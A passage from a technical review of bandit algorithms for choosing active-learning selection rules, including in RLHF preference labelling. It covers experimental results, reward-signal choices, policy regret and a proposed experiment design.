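The bandits did no better than combining the rules' rankings with equal weight. The simplest way to combine them is a Borda count, in which each rule gives one point to its last choice, two to the next and so on, and the candidate with the most points is labeled. *Combining active learning suggestions* recommends this or a similar method because it needs neither a reward nor a test set.

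### Tests with deep networks

Training a deep network takes so long that developers usually collect labels in a few large batches. A bandit that follows one rule per batch may get only ten rewards in a run.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TAILOR, instead gets a reward from every label. The reward is inversely proportional to the number of examples of that class already in the labelled set. If the set has 100 cats and four lynxes, another cat gives a reward of 1/100 and another lynx gives 1/4, before a constant scaling factor. TAILOR tracks how often each rule finds each class and uses Thompson sampling to pick a rule for each place in the batch.

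Zhang and colleagues report that TAILOR's accuracy is similar to or better than that of the best single rule on nine of ten image datasets. They also prove that its regret grows at most as B√(MT), ignoring logarithms, for M rules and T batches of B labels. This regret compares TAILOR with the best rule for each batch's class weights, so the best rule can change from batch to batch, as in dynamic regret. However, the proof assumes that each rule finds each class at a constant rate throughout the run. Rewarding balanced classes suits datasets with rare classes, but the reward doesn't directly measure whether the classifier improved.

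Gupta and Lopez's October 2026 test is less favourable to bandits. It covers seven combinations of task and rule set, with six to ten rounds of labelling each. Two of the bandits, ALBL and UCB, use one rule for each batch. UCB chooses the rule with the highest optimistic estimate. The "equal split" baseline divides each batch evenly among the rules. FractAL is Gupta and Lopez's own method.

| Task | Random | Equal split | ALBL | UCB | FractAL | Best single rule |
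|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three rules (accuracy, %) | 69.4 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10, eight rules (accuracy, %) | 69.4 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Metabolic network (error, lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Robot arm (error, lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Diamond prices (error, lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
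| Gene effects, myeloid cells (precision-recall score) | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.432 | 0.436 | 0.438 |
| Gene effects, T cells (precision-recall score) | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.364 | 0.370 |

When choosing among three rules on CIFAR-10, both bandits ended about two points below random selection. One of the rules was CoreSet, which does very badly on this dataset, and ALBL kept switching back to it. On the five other tasks, both bandits beat random selection, but so did the equal split. The equal split did slightly better than ALBL in five of the seven rows, so most of ALBL's advantage came from using several rules rather than from learning which was best. Neither bandit beat the best single rule on any task.

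FractAL was the only adaptive method that never did worse than random selection. It gives every rule part of each batch, then estimates how much each part helped. For this it uses influence functions, which approximate how the error on a validation set would change if some training points counted for more. Each rule's share p of the next batch is then proportional to

p · exp(η · r̄)

where r̄ is a running average of the rule's estimated rewards and η scales the largest of them, ignoring signs, to 3. If three rules have equal shares and average rewards of 2, 0 and −1, their next shares are about 94%, 5% and 1%. A small minimum share keeps every rule in use.

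This update resembles EXP3's, but the important difference seems to be that every rule gets its own reward in every round. Gupta and Lopez also tested a bandit that splits each batch but learns only from the overall validation result. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than an equal split.

When choosing among three rules on CIFAR-10, FractAL improved on random selection by less than half as much as the best rule did. It also relies on a labelled validation set, which had 1,024 images on top of roughly 5,000 for training. Random selection doesn't need a validation set to choose points, so a developer without one could label that many more training images instead.

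## Can such a bandit work when the policy itself moves the pool?

As of early December 2026, no published work seems to have tested a bandit over selection rules inside RLHF. Researchers have used bandits to choose other things while a language model trains, such as which reward model scores its responses or which kind of problem it trains on. One such bandit beat random choice, but its feedback needed no human labels. A bandit over selection rules would probably have to use up some labels to learn which rule works. Its choices would also change the pool on which it compares the rules.

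Some RLHF methods already have a parameter that such a bandit could set. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) chooses one side of each comparison by blending two rules with a weight α. Setting α to 1 favours strong responses, and setting it to 0 favours the comparison with the most uncertain outcome. A bandit could adjust α during training if it had a usable reward.

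### A bandit over reward models

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, generated 30 responses to each prompt. For every batch of 16 prompts, a contextual bandit picked one of four reward models to rank the responses, and the policy trained on ten random pairs per prompt. The latest policy generated each new set of responses, so the pool changed with the policy, as it does in online RLHF.

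The table gives average accuracy on three tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| How the reward model was chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random for each batch | 74.74 |
| Each model in turn | 74.95 |
| Top of a public leaderboard | 74.87 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the four models agreed most | 75.41 |
| Bandit | 76.32 |
| Bandit trained on other prompts, then frozen | 76.24 |
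| Bandit with answer accuracy as its reward | 73.87 |

Most of these figures come from single runs. Over five runs, the bandit beat the leaderboard's top model by 1.2 to 1.9 points on each test, with standard deviations below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs with random choice.

Adapting during the run may have contributed little to the gain, because the frozen bandit did almost as well. A version of EXP3, which kept adapting but ignored the prompts, averaged 76.4. A fixed mixture with the right proportions might therefore have been enough on these tests, but the only mixtures tried gave the four reward models equal shares. Matching models to prompts may matter more when requests are varied. On ordinary user prompts, the bandit used one reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts and preferred two others for creative writing.

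The reward for LASeR's bandit was the negative of the policy's training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This would be a bad reward for choosing selection rules. The DPO loss is 0.05 on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly with 95% confidence, and 0.69 on a pair it cannot rank, so a bandit rewarded for low loss would learn to prefer whichever rule picks the most predictable pairs. In LASeR, all four reward models judged randomly drawn pairs, which limits this problem.

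### Bandits over labellers and prompts

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets an algorithm choose which labeller to ask. In the main test, a recommender had to learn which of three conferences had the most relevant papers for a student. At each of 1,000 steps, it either recommended a conference or asked one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors' answers ranged from random to almost perfect. Across 20 versions of the task with 25 runs each, the recommender earned more reward when it chose which professor to ask than when the professor was picked at random. With professors picked at random, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

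A less accurate labeller is sometimes more useful. In this model, a labeller with rationality β prefers the better item with probability σ(β × gap). At β = 0.5, this is 62% for a gap of 1 and 82% for a gap of 3, so repeated answers show how large the gap is. At β = 50, both probabilities are practically 100%, so the answers show only which item is better.

The mix of papers at each conference stayed the same whatever the recommender did, so this test had no drift. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) studied labeller selection with PEBBLE, where the policy does change the pool. It also compared three query rules: disagreement between reward models, similarity between the two clips, and a blend of both. On a walking-robot task, all three did about equally well. On a pole-balancing task, similarity alone made the policy worse and the blend made it better. A blend with no learning can therefore work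 even when one of its rules fails alone, which makes it a serious alternative to a bandit.

In reasoning tasks, bandits choose what the policy practises on. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats categories of problem as the options and keeps a running estimate Q of each category's value:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

where r is the latest reward. With α at 0.1, a result loses 90% of its weight after 22 further updates, so the estimates can follow a changing policy without restarts. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses the same approach for whole domains. It points out that the algorithm stays the same whichever signal provides r, so the signal determines what the training optimises. Earlier versions favoured domains in which the policy was improving, regardless of whether practice there helped in other domains.

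These methods work on problems with checkable answers, so they can compute a reward after every update without human labels. Bandits can still fail with this feedback. *StraTune* (2026) tested three bandits that chose among three strategies for revising a language model's reusable skills. None beat the best fixed or replayed schedule on any of four datasets. A language model that chose the strategies itself scored higher than every bandit, by 0.2 to 27.5 points.

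### What should earn a reward?

A bandit over selection rules needs a measure of how much the latest labels helped. The most direct one is the reward model's gain in accuracy on fresh held-out pairs, drawn at random from the current policy's outputs. Suppose a batch of labels corrects the model's prediction on 3% of these pairs and makes it wrong on another 2%. Accuracy rises by one point, but measuring that gain with a standard error of half a point takes about 2,000 labeled held-out pairs, while a batch in the DeepMind experiments had only 64 labels.

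One way to save labels is to pick 16 of the 64 pairs in each batch at random and test the reward model on them before training on them. Collecting 2,000 test pairs would take 125 batches, and the policy would keep changing during that time. The old and new reward models also need to be tested on the same pairs. Anthropic's final reward model was less accurate on pairs from later policies, so comparing accuracy across stages would penalise whichever rule was in use late in training.

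The change in the policy's win rate is a bandit reward closer to what the developer wants, but it is harder to measure. When two policies are nearly equal, measuring the win rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 10,000 comparisons. The bandit also gets this reward later, because the policy must first train on the new reward model's scores. The reward also includes the judge's mistakes, such as the Beaver labeller's preference for empty responses.

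Using the fall in ensemble disagreement as the bandit's reward needs no extra labels, and the fall can be measured as soon as the reward model has trained. But disagreement is only weakly related to error, and this reward favours any rule that selects pairs by the same measure. It can also reward a loss of variety. If a policy writes 16 identical responses, each reward head gives them all the same score, so the disagreement about which is better falls to zero.

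| Reward | Extra labels for a standard error of half a point | When it arrives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain on held-out pairs | About 2,000 | After labelling and a refit | Near-ties count as much as clear cases |
| Change in win rate | About 10,000 | After further policy training and judging | The judge's mistakes |
| Fall in disagreement | None | After a refit | Favours repetitive outputs |
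| Low training loss | None | Immediately after training | Favours predictable pairs |

Splitting each batch among the rules, as FractAL does, would make better use of held-out labels. Gupta and Lopez calculate the reward for rule k as

r_k = ∇L_heldᵀ H⁻¹ ḡ_k

Here L_held is the loss on the held-out data, H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and ḡ_k is the average gradient of the training loss over the points that rule k selected. One held-out set works for every rule. These rewards agreed fairly well with rewards based on retraining (rank correlation 0.7), though Gupta and Lopez warn that the method can be fragile in deep networks. In RLHF, the formula would capture only a rule's effect on the reward model, not its effect on what the policy writes next.

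### When today's choice changes tomorrow's pool

Suppose the pool can be wide or narrow. Following rule A leaves a narrow pool for the next round, and following rule B leaves a wide one. The rules earn these rewards per round:

| Pool | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Rule A earns 0.2 more than rule B on either pool, so a bandit that compares them on the same pool will settle on A. Starting from a wide pool, A earns 0.8 once and then 0.3 per round, or 30.5 over 100 rounds. B would have earned 60 over the same 100 rounds.

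Ordinary regret does not detect this loss. It asks what B would have earned on the pools that A produced, and the answer is only 10.5. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a different standard, policy regret, in 2012. Write r_t(k | h) for the reward from rule k at step t after a history of choices h, and a_t for the bandit's own choice. Then

ordinary regret = max over k of Σ r_t(k | a₁, …, a_{t−1}) − Σ r_t(a_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1})

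policy regret = max over k of Σ r_t(k | k, …, k) − Σ r_t(a_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1})

In "policy regret", "policy" means the learner's way of choosing, not the model being trained. In the example, always following A has an ordinary regret of zero but a policy regret of 29.5. DEAL's dynamic regret, like ordinary regret, does not capture this kind of loss.

One remedy is to follow each rule for a block of rounds before judging it. With blocks of ten rounds, A earns 3.5 when it follows a block of B, and B earns 5.5 when it follows a block of A, so the comparison now favours B. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that this kind of remedy works when a choice affects rewards for a limited number of rounds. When the effects can last indefinitely, no bandit can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero.

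In RLHF, the effects may well last for the whole run, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Retraining the policy from its original starting point, as in periodic collection, removes some of this history, but the labels collected under earlier rules remain in the training data.

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* first describes its task as a planning problem whose state is the current policy, then makes it manageable by treating it as a bandit, which ignores how a choice affects later states. Freedman and colleagues kept the planning problem, but their state was a few fixed utilities and probabilities. Simulating how each selection rule would change a language model over many rounds would take far more computation.

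Bandits over selection rules have done well where the target is fixed. In *Portfolio Allocation for Bayesian Optimization*, Brochu, Hoffman and de Freitas (2010) used one to search for the maximum of a function that took substantial resources to evaluate but did not change as a result of the search. The bandit outperformed the best single rule. *Simple Extensions of Single-Objective Acquisition Functions and Hedge Strategies* (2026) notes that even in this setting, the bandit's guarantee covers the choice of rule, not how well the search performs.

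In 2017, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues studied a related problem, "corralling", in which the options are themselves learners. A learner improves only if it gets data, so a bandit may drop one that starts poorly but would have become good. Their algorithm adjusts its updates so that a rarely chosen learner can recover.

Sharing one set of labels and one reward model among the selection rules makes the problem milder but does not remove it. For instance, the rule that picks the widest gaps in implicit reward cannot help in the first round. In Zhao and Jun's tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually produced a reward model about as accurate as the one from their own method. A bandit that evaluated uncertainty sampling early might have dropped it. The rules also cannot share a policy the way they share labels, so showing what each of four rules would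 achieve alone takes four policies, each with its own sequence of outputs.

### How many rounds are there to learn from?

DEAL's bound gives a rough idea of how long a bandit needs. Pang and colleagues derived it for rewards that lie between 0 and 1 and change within a fixed budget. For N = 4 rules, T = 300 rounds and a variation budget of V = 3, the restart interval is

(4 · ln 4)^(1/3) · (300 / 3)^(2/3) ≈ 38.1, rounded up to 39 rounds

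and the regret is at most an unknown constant C times

(4 · ln 4 · 3)^(1/3) · 300^(2/3) ≈ 114

The largest possible regret is 300. If C were 1, the bandit could fall short of the best sequence of rules by up to 38% of the maximum reward. If C were above 2.6, the bound would allow a regret of 300 and so guarantee nothing.

Running 300 rounds with 64 labels each uses 19,200 labels, close to the DeepMind experiment's headline figure. The next table shows the same number of labels spread over fewer rounds. The exploration rate, set according to the theorem, is how much of each choice is random.

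| Labels per round | Rounds | Variation budget | Restart interval | Exploration rate | Regret term, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 300 | 3 | 39 | 0.29 | 114 of 300 (38%) |
| 640 | 30 | 3 | 9 | 0.60 | 25 of 30 (82%) |
| 2,400 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.64 | 7.1 of 8 (89%) |

The middle row also describes a bandit that gets labels in small batches but follows each rule in blocks of ten rounds. The blocks make the comparison between rules fairer, but they give the bandit only a tenth as many decisions to learn from.

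Periodic collection is the hardest case because it gives the bandit so few rounds. In the DeepMind setup, 200,000 labels in rounds of 25,600 would last about eight rounds, and Anthropic's weekly updates ran for about five weeks. With eight rounds, the theorem covers only variation budgets from 0.25 to 2, and even a budget of 0.25 leaves a regret term of 4.5 out of 8. This bound describes the worst case, and a bandit could do better in practice if one rule were much better than the others. But in Gupta and Lopez's gene-effect tasks, which had six rounds, the bandits never settled on a stable choice, although they beat random selection. Each batch had 35 labels, and the validation set needed another 40.

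More rounds mean smaller batches, which make the reward from each round harder to measure. A batch of 2,400 labels may change the reward model noticeably, but the effect of 64 could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. Splitting every batch among four rules would give 32 separate rewards in eight rounds, provided that the attribution formula works for reward models.

### An experiment that could settle it

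A fair test could follow the design of Oh and colleagues and vary only the judge and the selection rule. It would compare seven methods:

- random selection;
- ensemble disagreement alone;
- SEA's mixture of likely reward and disagreement alone;
- a coverage rule alone;
- a fixed mixture that gives each of these four rules a quarter of every batch;
- a bandit over the four rules;
- a replay, which follows the sequence of rules that the bandit chose in a different run.

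Comparing the bandit with the fixed mixture separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of variety. Comparing it with the replay tests whether the bandit adapts to its own run or has only found a schedule that works across runs. If the replay did as well as the bandit, a developer could work out the schedule once with a simulated labeller and use no human labels to compute the bandit's rewards.

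Every method would get 19,200 labels, including any that the bandit uses to calculate its reward. A bandit that sets aside 16 random pairs per batch for testing would use 4,800 labels this way over 300 rounds, and the other methods could use those labels as they choose. Every method must also get the same amount of compute. Random selection needs no ensemble, so it could use the spare compute to train the policy more or to label extra pairs with the reward model. The comparison would run once with 300 rounds and once with eight, to show whether a bandit fails because it gets too little feedback.

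An extra step would measure how misleading same-pool comparisons are. At a few points in training, the researchers would make four copies of the policy and reward model and train each for 20 rounds, using a different rule in each copy. If the rule that looks best after one round is no longer best after 20, the bandit is learning from the wrong comparison. Each set of copies would take 5,120 labels, so this is practical only with a simulated labeller.

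The number of runs matters as much as the experimental design. If final scores have a standard deviation of two points across runs, detecting a true two-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 63. Oh and colleagues used three runs per combination. Zhao and Jun averaged 50, but trained only reward models. Testing seven methods under two schedules, with 16 runs per combination, would take 224 runs, or roughly 12,000 GPU-hours at the rate AERO needed for a one-billion-parameter policy.

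A judge that supplied none of the training labels should score the final policies. The best two or three methods would then need a smaller trial with people, because a simulated labeller doesn't reproduce human delays or the fatigue of judging close pairs.
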